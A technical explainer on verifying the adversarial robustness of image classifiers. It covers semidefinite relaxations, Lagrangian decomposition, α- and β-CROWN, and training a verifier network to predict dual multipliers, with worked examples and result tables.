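Multi-neuron relaxations add inequalities that jointly restrict the outputs of several neurons. Useful inequalities are hard to find because there are many possible groups of neurons, and the exact description of even one group can be long. Some of the tighter formulations can need exponentially many inequalities.

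Semidefinite relaxations link neurons through products of their variables. The conditions $a \ge 0$, $a \ge z$ and $a(a - z) = 0$ exactly describe a ReLU with input $z$ and output $a$. Only the last is hard to handle, because it multiplies variables. The relaxation introduces a new variable for every product of two variables and arranges these new variables in a matrix. If the entries are the actual products, the matrix has rank one. The relaxation drops this rank condition and requires only that the matrix be positive semidefinite (have no negative eigenvalues), which makes the problem convex. The number of variables grows with the square of the number of neurons.

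Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, compared the two approaches with CROWN on the same 200 test pictures per classifier. PRIMA is a multi-neuron method and SDP-FO a semidefinite one. Each entry gives the share of pictures certified and the average time per picture:

| Classifier | CROWN | PRIMA | SDP-FO | Not broken by PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CNN-A-Adv | 1.0%, 0.1 s | 44.5%, 136 s | 43.4%, over 20 h | 76.5% |
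| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv | 21.5%, 0.5 s | 38.0%, 344 s | 32.8%, over 25 h | 65.0% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv | 35.5%, 0.6 s | 41.5%, 4.8 s | 39.6%, over 25 h | 50.0% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Mix | 23.5%, 0.4 s | 37.5%, 34 s | 39.6%, over 25 h | 53.0% |

The semidefinite method certified more than the multi-neuron one on only one of these four classifiers, although it took at least several hundred times as long on all of them. It needs two to three hours on a GPU for each wrong class, and it sometimes fails to converge. More computation also doesn't always certify many more inputs. On another CIFAR-10 classifier, a residual network, Wang and colleagues report that CROWN certified 24.1% of inputs and PRIMA 24.8%, and attacks showed that no method could certify more than 24.8%.

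### Lagrangian decomposition

Even within the single-neuron limit, some duals are easier to optimise than others. In *Lagrangian Decomposition for Neural Network Verification*, Bunel, De Palma and colleagues (2020) derived a dual with the same optimum as that of Dvijotham and colleagues but half as many multipliers. They compute lower bounds on the margin, whereas here we reverse the signs to get upper bounds on the violation.

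The first step is to relax each ReLU to its triangle. The second is to make two copies of every hidden neuron's input. The copy $z^A_k$ is what the affine layer produces, and the copy $z^B_k$ is what enters the ReLU. The problem becomes

$$\max \; q^\top x_K + d \quad \text{subject to} \quad z^A_k = W_k x_k + b_k, \quad (z^B_k, x_{k+1}) \in \text{triangle}, \quad z^A_k = z^B_k,$$

with the picture $x_0$ in its box. Only the last condition connects one layer's ReLUs to the layer before. Replacing it with a penalty on disagreement, with one multiplier $\rho$ per neuron, gives

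$$g_{\text{dec}}(\rho) = \max \; q^\top x_K + d + \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \rho_k^\top \left(z^B_k - z^A_k\right).$$

As before, the multipliers can be any real numbers, because the penalty is zero in every actual run of the network. For fixed $\rho$, the problem again splits into one small problem per neuron. Each maximises a linear function over a triangle, so we only need to check the three corners $(l, 0)$, $(0, 0)$ and $(u, u)$. The part for the picture has the same formula as before.

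Bunel and colleagues proved that $g_{\text{dec}}(\mu) \le g(\lambda, \mu)$ for every $\lambda$, so this bound is never worse than the earlier one with the same multipliers $\mu$. All three corners of the triangle lie on the ReLU's graph, so the record that attains $g_{\text{dec}}(\mu)$ satisfies every equation $x_{k+1} = h(z_k)$, and the terms with $\lambda$ vanish. That record is also a candidate in the earlier relaxed problem, so the maximum of that problem is at least as large.

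The difference can be large. In the doubling example, with multipliers (−1, 0.5) for the two neurons' inputs, the decomposition gives a bound of 1. The earlier dual also needs multipliers for the neurons' outputs. Setting those to zero gives a bound of 4, while the matching values (−2, 1), which the worked example used from the start, give 1. *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2021) proves that matching values, which make the outputs' coefficients zero, always give the same bound as the decomposition. The decomposition therefore amounts to setting the output multipliers by a formula, which leaves a smaller space to search that still contains the optimum.

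### Subgradient and proximal steps

Dvijotham and colleagues minimised their dual objective by subgradient descent, a version of gradient descent for functions with kinks. Bunel and colleagues used the same method on the decomposition. For lower bounds on the margin, the steps increase the objective, and the method is called supergradient ascent.

Evaluating $g_{\text{dec}}$ gives a subgradient as well as the bound, because it identifies a record that attains the maximum, and the disagreement $z^B - z^A$ in that record is a subgradient. In the doubling example, the multipliers (−0.8, 0.5) give a bound of 1.4. The ReLUs' side of the record has neuron inputs of 1 and 0, while the picture's side has $x = -1$, which makes them −1 and −2. The disagreement is therefore (2, 2), and subtracting 0.05 times that from the multipliers gives (−0.9, 0.4), where the bound is 1.2. A step four times as long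 would have given (−1.2, 0.1) and a bound of 2.2. Both new bounds are valid, but 2.2 is worse than the original 1.4, so these methods need a carefully chosen schedule of step sizes.

The proximal method partly avoids this choice. It subtracts a squared penalty, $\frac{1}{2\eta}\|z^B - z^A\|^2$, from the quantity to maximise, where $\eta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The maximisation no longer has a closed-form solution, so the solver approximates it with the Frank–Wolfe algorithm. Each step of the algorithm replaces the penalised objective with a linear one, solves that exactly as before, and moves part of the way towards the solution, using a formula for the best distance. The solver then updates the multipliers by subtracting $(z^B - z^A)/\eta$. When it stops, it evaluates $g_{\text{dec}}$ at the current multipliers, which gives a valid bound even if the penalised problem is far from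 solved.

A subgradient step multiplies by each weight matrix and its transpose, which is about as much work as a forward and a backward pass through the classifier. Proximal steps take longer. To match running times in one experiment, Bunel and colleagues ran 260 steps on the earlier dual, 160 subgradient steps on the decomposition, and 100 proximal steps.

Given equal time per image on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier, subgradient steps on the decomposition gave consistently tighter bounds than subgradient steps on the earlier dual, and proximal steps gave even tighter bounds on average. Inserting the earlier solver's multipliers into $g_{\text{dec}}$ also tightened the bounds, but less than optimising the decomposition directly. Gurobi, a commercial linear programming solver, reached the exact optimum but took much longer. Stopping it early made its bounds significantly worse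 without saving a comparable amount of time, because each of its steps takes a long time.

Better bounds also shortened branch and bound. On the deepest of three CIFAR-10 networks, with a one-hour limit per property, the earlier dual took 509 seconds on average and timed out on 9.6% of properties. The subgradient method on the decomposition took 390 seconds and timed out on 7.2%, and the proximal method took 385 seconds and timed out on 6.8%. Gurobi took 3,007 seconds and timed out on 54%, partly because it ran on one CPU core and solved one subproblem at a time, while the other three methods ran on a GPU and bounded 200 subproblems together.

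In branch and bound, these solvers can start each new subproblem with the multipliers of its parent problem. De Palma and colleagues prove that one backward pass yields initial multipliers whose bound equals CROWN's, for both the decomposition and the earlier dual. A trained verifier network should therefore at least beat these multipliers, which need no training. Each solver step after initialization improves the bound less than the one before. The solver of De Palma and colleagues therefore starts with few steps per subproblem and adds more only when they become a more efficient use of time than further splitting.

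### α-CROWN: tuning the slopes

CROWN sets each lower line's slope by a fixed rule, but every slope between 0 and 1 is valid. In *Fast and Complete*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tuned the slopes using gradients, a method now called α-CROWN. Each step computes the bound by backward substitution, differentiates it with respect to the slopes, moves the slopes in the direction that improves the bound, and resets any slope that has left the interval from 0 to 1. In the doubling example, this would move a slope of 1 towards ½ and the bound from 2 towards 1. The solver can stop after any step, because the bound from its current slopes is valid.

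The slopes are dual variables in another form. If the limits on the hidden neurons stay fixed, the best slopes give exactly the optimum of the triangle program. α-CROWN can still beat a linear programming solver because it computes the limits by the same substitution, so they depend on slopes too. A gradient step can tighten the limits, which shrinks the triangles and improves the output bound. A linear program has to treat the limits as constants to stay linear. In an example run by Xu and colleagues, α-CROWN started with a much looser bound than the linear program but soon overtook it. A new linear program with the improved limits then gave a slightly tighter bound than α-CROWN.

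Tuning the limits makes the problem non-convex and much larger. Each hidden neuron's limits come from a separate bounding problem, which has its own slopes for all earlier layers. A network with $L$ layers of $d$ neurons therefore needs on the order of $L^2 d^2$ slopes. Wang and colleagues cut this to the order of $L^2 d$ by sharing slopes among the neurons of a layer.

Xu and colleagues found gradient tuning on a GPU to be ten to a hundred times faster than solving a linear program. In branch and bound, α-CROWN took 82 seconds per property on the deep CIFAR-10 network, compared with 230 for Lagrangian decomposition with the same splitting rule. On the hardest properties of the smallest network, the two methods took about the same time, at 634 and 628 seconds.

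### β-CROWN: multipliers for the splits

This kind of substitution has a weakness when used in branch and bound. Splitting a neuron into on and off cases makes it linear in each case, and α-CROWN uses that. But each case also adds an inequality, such as $z_j \ge 0$, that excludes some of the pictures, and α-CROWN leaves it out when maximising over the whole box. It may then bound subproblems that contain no pictures because their splits contradict each other. Xu and colleagues proved that branch and bound with such a method is incomplete, and they occasionally called a linear programming solver to make the search complete.

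Wang and colleagues included the inequalities in the substitution by giving each split a multiplier $\beta_j \ge 0$. They add $\beta_j z_j$ to the violation in the part where $z_j \ge 0$ and subtract it in the part where $z_j < 0$. This never lowers the violation for a picture that belongs to the part, so the maximum over the whole box is still a valid upper bound.

For example, suppose two inputs lie between −1 and 1, the quantity to bound is $2x_2 - x_1$, and an earlier split requires $x_1 - x_2 \ge 0$. Ignoring the split gives a bound of 3. With the multiplier, the bound is the maximum of

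$$2x_2 - x_1 + \beta(x_1 - x_2), \quad \text{which is} \quad |2 - \beta| + |\beta - 1|.$$

At $\beta = 0.5$ the bound is 2, and at $\beta = 1$ it is 1, the true maximum under the split. Branch and bound can also use these multipliers to detect empty subproblems. If a split required $x_1 + x_2 - 3 \ge 0$, which no input satisfies, the term $\beta(x_1 + x_2 - 3)$ would be at most $-\beta$ everywhere. Raising $\beta$ would then lower the bound without limit, so branch and bound could discard the subproblem.

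A β-CROWN step adjusts the slopes and the split multipliers together, then resets any negative $\beta$ to zero. The computation per step grows with network size as CROWN's single pass does. One can stop after any step, as with the other solvers. With fixed limits, the best slopes and multipliers give the same bound as a linear program that includes the splits, so branch and bound becomes complete without linear programming.

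Wang and colleagues compared solvers on 100 properties for each of three CIFAR-10 networks, with a one-hour limit. The four solvers below all used the same rule for choosing which neuron to split. The solvers' developers reported most of the running times, so the hardware varies.

| Bounding method | Smallest network | Wide network | Deep network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programming | 2,368 s, 36% timeouts | 2,871 s, 49% | 2,751 s, 39% |
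| Lagrangian decomposition | 808 s, 20% | 506 s, 10% | 266 s, 4% |
| α-CROWN | 695 s, 17% | 496 s, 9% | 106 s, 1% |
| β-CROWN | 226 s, 6% | 118 s, 3% | 6 s, 0% |

Much of β-CROWN's speed comes from exploring many more branches in a given time. On the smallest network, it explored about 510,000 branches per property on average, in a tenth of the time that linear programming took to explore about 1,000.

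Branch and bound can also stop early and return the worst bound among the remaining parts. Using β-CROWN to compute the bounds, it certified more pictures than PRIMA and SDP-FO on all four classifiers in the earlier table (70.5%, 46.5%, 44.0% and 41.5%), taking at most 50 seconds per picture on average. β-CROWN relaxes only one neuron at a time, so each bound is still subject to the limit that Salman and colleagues described. Splitting overcomes this limit because every split replaces one neuron's triangle with two exact pieces.

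### Keeping the shape of the input set

Recent work has returned to the relaxation, particularly for adversaries limited in the total length of the change (the $\ell_2$ norm) instead of the change to each pixel. The allowed pictures then form a ball rather than a box. α-CROWN handles this badly because it works with separate limits for each neuron, and the corners of the smallest box around an $n$-dimensional ball are $\sqrt{n}$ times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. A CIFAR-10 picture has $n = 3{,}072$ values, which makes this factor about 55.

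SDP-CROWN (2025) added an ellipsoid to the box at each layer and derived the bounding lines for the ReLUs from a semidefinite relaxation. Its ellipsoids have axes parallel to the coordinate axes, so they are far too wide when a weight matrix turns a ball into a thin, slanted ellipsoid. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the slanted shape by recording that a layer's inputs have the form $Wx + b$, with $x$ in the previous layer's ellipsoid. It also lets the optimiser choose the slopes freely, whereas SDP-CROWN inherited them from α-CROWN.

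Handling the slanted shape exactly would require a large semidefinite condition at every step. Chiu and colleagues replace it with a stricter condition that is easier to check, using the fact that a symmetric matrix is positive semidefinite if each diagonal entry is at least as large as the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. Adjustable weights make this test less conservative, and the optimiser tunes them together with the multipliers. The bound is valid for any values. For convolutional layers, most entries of the matrix are zero, so the computation is manageable on a GPU.

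The gains are large on classifiers whose training did not limit how sharply their scores can change. Each entry again gives the share of pictures certified and the average time, with a limit of 150 seconds for methods that use branch and bound:

| Classifier and radius | α-CROWN | β-CROWN with splitting | SDP-CROWN | Affine-image | Affine-image with splitting | Not broken by PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
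| MNIST, trained on attacks, 0.25 | 0%, 2.5 s | 2.5%, 147 s | 33%, 7.8 s | 90.5%, 4.4 s | 96.5%, 7.0 s | 98.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training, 8/255 | 5%, 2.3 s | 24%, 105 s | 34.5%, 7.4 s | 51.5%, 21 s | 61.5%, 40 s | 75.5% |
| CIFAR-10, trained on attacks, 32/255 | 0.5%, 2.5 s | 12.5%, 122 s | 9%, 8.0 s | 39.5%, 25 s | 49%, 49 s | 63.5% |

On the five classifiers of this kind that Chiu and colleagues tested, the method without splitting certified 17 to 57.5 percentage points more pictures than the best earlier method. On nine classifiers trained to have slowly changing scores, where SDP-CROWN already did well, it certified 2 to 11.5 points more than SDP-CROWN. All of these results are for $\ell_2$ balls, though the method extends to other input sets, including the box of per-pixel changes. Chiu and colleagues describe existing bound propagation as highly effective for per-pixel changes,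 so α-CROWN and β-CROWN remain the natural comparison for a verifier network trained on that problem.

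## Training a network to predict the dual variables

The solvers described so far solve a separate problem for each wrong class of each picture. This is slow but possible for a finished classifier. It becomes impractical when training a classifier to be certifiable, because each update of the classifier's weights changes every dual problem. In their paper on training verifiers, Dvijotham and colleagues went through MNIST's 60,000 training pictures 90 times. With nine wrong classes per picture, that makes about 49 million dual problems, which would take more than five days at a hundredth of a second each.

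Dvijotham and colleagues instead trained a second network, the verifier, to predict good multipliers. They call the method predictor-verifier training, where the predictor is the classifier. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) surveys this kind of approach, called amortised optimisation. Training the network takes a lot of computation, but that work is spread over many later problems, each of which needs only one forward pass. This can be worthwhile when similar problems have similar solutions. In one of Amos's examples, from statistical inference, a trained network solves a batch of 1,024 problems in 0.4 milliseconds, while an ordinary optimiser needs 8 seconds to find solutions of the same quality.

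### From activations to a bound

The paper on training verifiers counts affine layers and activation layers separately. Each layer then has a single equation, $x_{k+1} = h_k(x_k)$, and a single list of multipliers, $\lambda_k$. Let $\lambda$ stand for all the lists together, $w$ for the classifier's weights and $\theta$ for the verifier's. For one picture, the computation has four steps:

1. The classifier runs on the original picture, which gives the activations $x_0, \dots, x_K$ of all its layers. Interval bound propagation gives their limits.
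2. The verifier takes the activations and the class label $y$ and outputs the multipliers, $\lambda = V_\theta(x_0, \dots, x_K, y)$.
3. The closed-form dual objective turns the multipliers into a bound on the violation, $g(\lambda; x_0, w)$.
4. Backpropagation computes how the bound would change with each of the verifier's weights, and the weights move in the direction that lowers it.

Training the verifier doesn't require a search for an adversarial perturbation at every step, as adversarial training does, because the dual objective gives a bound that holds for every input in the box. Each wrong class has its own bound and optimal multipliers, so the verifier must either output one set of multipliers per wrong class or take the wrong class as an additional input.

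### The joint loss and the algorithm

Dvijotham and colleagues train both networks on one loss:

$$\min_{w,\,\theta} \;\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ (1-\kappa)\, \ell\big(P_w(x), y\big) \;+\; \kappa \log\big(1 + g(V_\theta(\mathbf{x}, y);\, x, w)\big) \Big].$$

Here $P_w(x)$ is the classifier's output, $\mathbf{x}$ is the full list of activations, and $\ell$ is an ordinary classification loss such as cross-entropy. The number $\kappa$, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the bound relative to accuracy on unaltered pictures. It was set to 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and to 1 for MNIST and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. Setting $\kappa$ to 1 removes the classification loss, but the classifier still learns to classify because the original picture lies inside its own box. If the bound is below zero for every wrong class, the right class has the highest score at that picture too.

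The logarithm $\log(1+g)$ rises with the bound $g$, so minimising it for a single picture also minimises the bound. Its slope is $1/(1+g)$, which keeps pictures with very large bounds from dominating the training. But the logarithm is defined only for $g$ above −1, and a picture that the classifier gets right by a wide margin can easily have a bound below that. The slope also grows without limit as the bound approaches −1, so among certified pictures, those whose bounds least need lowering have the most influence on training. An implementation therefore needs a safeguard, such as a lower limit on the bound.

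An earlier loss does not have this problem. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, also trained classifiers on a dual bound, without a verifier network. They put the bounds for all wrong classes into the classification loss in place of the scores. With cross-entropy, and $v_i$ for the bound on wrong class $i$, this works out as

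$$\log\Big(1 + \sum_{i \ne y} e^{v_i}\Big),$$

which is defined for every value of the bounds. They proved that it is never smaller than the worst cross-entropy anywhere in the box.

The algorithm for the joint loss is ordinary stochastic gradient descent. Both networks start with random weights. At each step $t$, the algorithm draws a small batch of labelled pictures, estimates the loss $\hat{L}$ on it, and updates both networks with step size $\beta_t$:

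$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \beta_t \frac{\partial \hat{L}}{\partial \theta}, \qquad w \leftarrow w - \beta_t \frac{\partial \hat{L}}{\partial w}.$$

Both updates lower the same loss, so the two networks do not compete as they do in some other methods that train a pair of networks. The verifier's update tightens the bound for the current classifier, while the classifier's update makes the classifier more accurate and easier to certify. The classifier's weights affect the bound because they appear in the dual objective, determine the neurons' limits, and produce the activations that the verifier receives. Dvijotham and colleagues trained the two networks together, but the same procedure would train a verifier for an existing classifier if one froze $w$ and kept only the second term.

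### One training step without a target

The function $y = 2\,\text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(2x)$ is small enough to follow a training step by hand. Let $x$ lie within 1 of a nominal input $x^{\text{nom}}$, and let the verifier be a single linear layer that computes the two multipliers from the nominal input:

$$(t_1, t_2) = c + a\,x^{\text{nom}}, \qquad c = (-0.8,\, 0.5), \quad a = (0, 0).$$

The multipliers for the neurons' outputs keep their matching values, and for simplicity the loss is the bound itself, without the logarithm. For $x^{\text{nom}} = 0$ the verifier outputs (−0.8, 0.5). Near this point the second neuron's term is zero, and the dual objective is

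$$g = (t_1 + 2) + 0 + (t_1 + 2t_2) = 1.2 + 0 + 0.2 = 1.4.$$

Its derivative is $1 + 1 = 2$ with respect to $t_1$ and $0 + 2 = 2$ with respect to $t_2$. A gradient step of size 0.05 gives

$$(-0.8,\, 0.5) - 0.05 \cdot (2, 2) = (-0.9,\, 0.4), \qquad g = 1.1 + 0 + 0.1 = 1.2.$$

The step lowered the bound from 1.4 to 1.2 without using the best multipliers (−1, 0.5), the best bound (1) or the true maximum (0). With the logarithm, the gradient would be smaller by a factor of 2.4, so a step size of 0.12 would have the same effect.

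The subgradient solver took exactly the same step on this problem. Amos points out that such a solver is the special case in which there is only one problem and the network's weights are the solution itself. The verifier, however, uses the same $c$ for all inputs, so the step also lowered the bound at $x^{\text{nom}} = 0.5$ from 1.9 to 1.8, although it was not computed from that input.

The verifier needs nonzero slopes $a$ to give different inputs different multipliers. The slopes received no gradient because their gradient is proportional to $x^{\text{nom}}$, which was zero, but a batch with other nominal inputs can train them. Suppose the batch contains the nominal inputs −0.5, 0 and 0.5. The gradients with respect to the multipliers are then (0, 3), (2, 2) and (2, 1). Multiplying each by its nominal input and averaging gives (⅓, −⅓) for $a$, so the step makes the first slope negative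 and the second positive. These signs match the best verifier of this form, $(t_1, t_2) = (1 + x^{\text{nom}}) \cdot (-1, \tfrac12)$. For every nominal input between −1 and 1, its bound, $1 - (x^{\text{nom}})^2$, is the best that any multipliers give. A real classifier has thousands of neurons and no such simple formula for the multipliers, so the verifier has to be a larger network.

### Where labels enter

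The class label is used in three places. The classification loss $\ell$ compares it with the classifier's output, the property to prove is that no other class scores higher, and the verifier takes it as an input. Setting $\kappa = 1$ removes the first use. Neither the loss nor the algorithm uses labels from a solver.

The alternative, regression on solver labels, trains the verifier to minimise the squared distance to an optimiser's solutions. These labels take a lot of computation to produce, and Amos notes that distance can be a poor measure of quality, since equally large errors can have very different effects on the objective. In the example with $x^{\text{nom}} = 0$, the predictions (−0.8, 0.4) and (−0.8, 0.6) are equally far from the best multipliers, so regression would treat them as equally good, but their bounds are 1.2 and 1.6. Regression does have the advantage of using information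 about where the best solution lies, whereas a loss based on the objective uses only the slope at the current prediction and can get stuck.

In *Cheap Thrills*, Nguyen, Bhagavathula and colleagues (2026) first train a network on a small number of rough solutions, then continue without labels. On a synthetic problem with 100 variables and 100 constraints, generating 7,000 accurate labels took 28,118 seconds, while generating 800 rough ones took 400 seconds. Starting from the rough labels improved the average objective of one label-free method from −0.06 to −3.29 (lower is better), with slightly smaller constraint violations. But it increased the time that method needed to reach a given level of performance from 180 seconds to 480, including the time to generate the labels. With a slower method that enforces the constraints exactly, tested on a power-grid problem, the rough labels reduced the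 total time from 16,900 seconds to 9,534.

Much of the difficulty that Nguyen and colleagues address comes from non-convex problems with hard constraints. The dual objective is unconstrained and convex in the multipliers, so a verifier should need less help with training, though its loss is still non-convex in its weights. A single CROWN pass already yields decent multipliers, which would be easy to try as rough labels for pretraining.

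Class labels may also be unnecessary, at least when the classifier is already trained, though this is an inference that Dvijotham and colleagues did not test. The dual objective does not require the class $y$ to be correct, so one could use the classifier's own prediction and train the verifier on unlabelled pictures. The certificate would then mean that the prediction stays the same throughout the box. Wong and Kolter make this substitution at test time, when the true class is unknown, to flag pictures that someone may have altered. Using predictions could also make training more efficient. When the classifier gets a picture wrong, the property based on the true class is false and no multipliers can prove it, while the property based on the prediction at least holds at the original picture.

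The substitution would be dangerous in joint training. If $\kappa$ were 1 and every label came from the current classifier, a classifier that gave the same answer for every picture would satisfy the loss perfectly. Preventing this requires some true labels. *Self-training*, which *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) applies to robust classifiers, trains an intermediate model on labelled pictures, uses it to label a larger unlabelled set, and trains the final model on both. *LOT* (2022) uses the same method for classifiers with certified robustness. Combining self-training with a verifier network looks straightforward, because the joint loss works with any label.

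### Why the multipliers have to be free

An error in the predicted dual variables can invalidate the bound only if those variables must satisfy constraints, in which case even a small error can be enough.

The function $-x - \text{ReLU}(x)$ has a maximum of 1 for $x$ between −1 and 1, reached at $x = -1$. Replacing $\text{ReLU}(x)$ with a lower line $\alpha x$ gives an upper bound of $|1 + \alpha|$. This bound is valid for every slope $\alpha$ from 0 to 1, and ranges from 1 to 2. But if a network output $\alpha = -0.5$, the formula would give 0.5, which is invalid because it is below the true maximum.

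For this reason Dvijotham and colleagues rule out constrained duals, including Wong and Kolter's, but a verifier network could satisfy the constraints in Wong and Kolter's dual. There, a backward pass through the classifier computes nearly all of the dual variables from the ones in the layer above. The only free choice is a number between 0 and 1 at each ReLU that may be on or off. Wong and Kolter set this number to $u/(u-l)$. A verifier network could choose it instead by passing its raw output $r$ through a sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-r})$, which keeps it in the allowed range. The backward pass would then compute the rest, and every output of the verifier network would give a valid bound.

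α-CROWN keeps its slopes in the same range by clamping, which *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) describes as a projection onto the valid settings. Clamping is less suitable as the last layer of a network, because a raw output outside the interval receives no gradient and may never return.

Dvijotham and colleagues note that rewriting Wong and Kolter's dual as a backward pass builds in the constraints but makes the problem non-convex. Constraints that tie many variables together are harder to build in, because the network has to compute some variables from the others or an extra layer has to repair its output. Nguyen and colleagues warn that iterative repair layers complicate training. Free multipliers need only a plain linear output layer.

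### Three verifier architectures

Dvijotham and colleagues tried three verifier designs. The constant verifier outputs zero for every multiplier and has no weights to train. Training with it amounts to training the classifier on interval bounds. It is the baseline for judging whether learned multipliers help.

The direct verifier has a separate small network for each layer of the classifier. The network for layer $k$ takes the activations $x_k$ and the class label as input and outputs $\lambda_k$. It has a fully connected layer with 200 units and a ReLU, followed by a fully connected layer with one output per multiplier.

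Each of these small networks predicts its multipliers using only its own inputs, but the dual objective links neighbouring layers, so the predictions may not match. In the doubling example, a mismatch between the two sets of multipliers raised the bound from 1 to 4. The backward-forward verifier addresses this with a design based on dynamic programming, a method for problems that break into a chain of stages.

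The dual objective is such a chain. Each of its terms depends on the multipliers of one layer or of two adjacent layers:

$$g(\lambda) = f_0(\lambda_0) + \sum_{k=1}^{K-1} f_k(\lambda_{k-1}, \lambda_k) + f_K(\lambda_{K-1}).$$

Suppose somebody has already fixed $\lambda_k$. The best total for all the later terms then depends only on $\lambda_k$, not on any earlier choice. Call it $F_k(\lambda_k)$. One can compute these functions from the last layer backwards:

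$$F_{K-1}(\lambda_{K-1}) = f_K(\lambda_{K-1}), \qquad F_k(\lambda_k) = \min_{m} \; \big[ F_{k+1}(m) + f_{k+1}(\lambda_k, m) \big],$$

where $m$ runs over all possible choices of $\lambda_{k+1}$.

A forward pass then reads off the best multipliers. It first picks the $\lambda_0$ that minimises $f_0 + F_0$, then the best $\lambda_1$ given that $\lambda_0$, and so on:

$$\lambda_k^* = \arg\min_{\lambda_k} \; f_k(\lambda_{k-1}^*, \lambda_k) + F_k(\lambda_k).$$

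This would solve the dual problem exactly if one could store the functions $F_k$. In general one can't, because each is a function of hundreds or thousands of variables and may have no closed form. The backward-forward verifier keeps the order of the computation and replaces each step with a small network. The backward networks $G_k$ pass a summary $\eta_k$ down from the output, and the forward networks $E_k$ turn the summaries into multipliers:

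$$\eta_{K-1} = G_{K-1}(x_K, y), \qquad \eta_k = G_k(\eta_{k+1}, x_{k+1}),$$
$$\lambda_0 = E_0(\eta_0, x_0), \qquad \lambda_k = E_k(\lambda_{k-1}, \eta_k).$$

Each $G_k$ is a single layer of 200 ReLU units, and each $E_k$ has two layers like those of the direct verifier. Dvijotham and colleagues train the whole chain on the final bound instead of training $\eta_k$ to match $F_k$, so dynamic programming motivates how the networks are connected but does not guarantee good multipliers.

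Both trained designs produce one number per multiplier from a layer of 200 units, so the output layers become large when the classifier is large. For the classifier with 230,000 hidden units that Gowal and colleagues trained, the output layers would need at least 46 million weights. Amos observes that networks that predict a whole solution in one pass tend to work best when the solution has at most hundreds or thousands of entries. A convolutional verifier that shares its weights across positions would be smaller, but Dvijotham and colleagues describe only fully connected verifiers.

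### Growing the box and penalising the multipliers

Dvijotham and colleagues found that training did not work well with the full $\epsilon$ from the start, so they raised $\epsilon$ linearly from zero to its final value over the first half of training. When $\epsilon$ is zero, the box contains only the original picture, and every neuron's lower and upper limits coincide. The bound from the dual objective then equals the actual violation whatever the multipliers are. The classifier therefore starts with an ordinary classification task, even when $\kappa$ is 1, and the verifier has nothing to learn. As the box grows, the choice of multipliers begins to matter, and the verifier gradually has more to learn.

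They also added an $L_1$ penalty ($10^{-6}$ times the sum of the multipliers' absolute values) to the loss, to make the verifier concentrate on a small subset of the multipliers. The penalty also keeps a multiplier at the safe default of zero unless moving it improves the bound. The penalty is weak, and at the best multipliers in the doubling example it would add only 0.0000015 to a bound of 1.

The other settings were conventional. The researchers used Adam, a common variant of stochastic gradient descent, with an initial learning rate of 0.001. Training took 90 passes through the data for MNIST, in batches of 100 images, and 80 passes for SVHN and 240 for CIFAR-10, both in batches of 50.

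### Unfamiliar inputs and poorly trained verifiers

Amortised methods often fail on inputs unlike their training data. When a verifier network fails this way, its bound becomes looser but remains sound, because weak duality holds for any multipliers. The bound is therefore valid for a blurred image, an image from another dataset, or a classifier whose weights have changed since the verifier was trained, provided that the dual objective uses the new weights and limits. Someone could design an image for which the verifier outputs very poor multipliers, but this could only prevent a proof of robustness.

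The bound can become useless, however. Suppose the linear verifier $(1 + x^{\text{nom}}) \cdot (-1, \tfrac12)$, which is perfect for nominal inputs between −1 and 1, receives $x^{\text{nom}} = 5$. It outputs (−6, 3). Both neurons are now always on, with inputs between 4 and 6 and between 8 and 12, and the dual objective gives

$$g = (-6 + 2) \cdot 4 + (3 - 1) \cdot 12 + 0 = 8.$$

The true maximum is still 0, and interval bound propagation gives a bound of 4. The verifier's multipliers give a bound of 8, which is correct but looser than the bound without any multipliers.

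A simple precaution is to evaluate the dual objective at zero as well and keep the smaller of the two bounds. The result is never worse than interval bound propagation, and the limits this check needs are already available. A more thorough remedy is to run a solver starting from the verifier's multipliers. The dual objective is convex, so a bad starting point may slow the solver but can't trap it in a poor local minimum. In this case the solver would approach (−2, 1), where the bound is 0. Dvijotham and colleagues report bounds for their classifiers both straight from the verifier and after further optimisation at test time.

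Whenever a predicted solution can be checked quickly, Amos likewise recommends accepting it if it is good and passing it to a standard solver if it is not. With dual bounds the check is immediate, since a bound below zero is already a proof of robustness. If the bound is positive, optimising the same dual further will help only if the verifier's multipliers were poor. Running a quick attack first would at least remove some of the images that no method can certify.

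A verifier trained this way may not give a solver the best starting point. Its loss rewards a low bound at the first prediction, but a different prediction might lead to a lower bound after ten more solver steps. Amos distinguishes such warm starts from *semi-amortised* models, which include the solver's steps in the network and train through them. This takes more computation because the gradient has to pass back through every step. In variational inference, a family of methods for fitting statistical models, one comparison found that the extra training signal helped.

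## Results of training the classifier and the verifier together

In May 2018, Dvijotham and colleagues tested predictor-verifier training on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10. The classifier was a small convolutional network comparable to the one Wong and Kolter used. It had two convolutional layers with 16 and 32 channels, a fully connected layer of 100 units, and an output layer of 10. The adversary could change each pixel by up to 0.1 on MNIST, 0.01 on SVHN and 0.03 on CIFAR-10.

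The three baselines were ordinary training, adversarial training (which attacks the classifier as it learns and adds the altered pictures to the training set), and Wong and Kolter's training on a dual bound. Wong and Kolter had not tried their method on CIFAR-10.

### Error rates and training times

| Dataset | Training method | Error on unaltered pictures | Error under PGD | Verified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
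| MNIST | Ordinary | 0.77% | 52.94% | 100% |
| | Adversarial | 0.60% | 4.66% | 100% |
| | Wong and Kolter | 1.80% | 4.11% | 5.82% |
| | Predictor-verifier | 1.20% | 2.87% | 4.44% |
| SVHN | Ordinary | 6.57% | 87.45% | 100% |
| | Adversarial | 7.04% | 23.63% | 100% |
| | Wong and Kolter | 20.38% | 33.74% | 40.67% |
| | Predictor-verifier | 16.59% | 33.14% | 37.56% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 26.27% | 99.99% | 100% |
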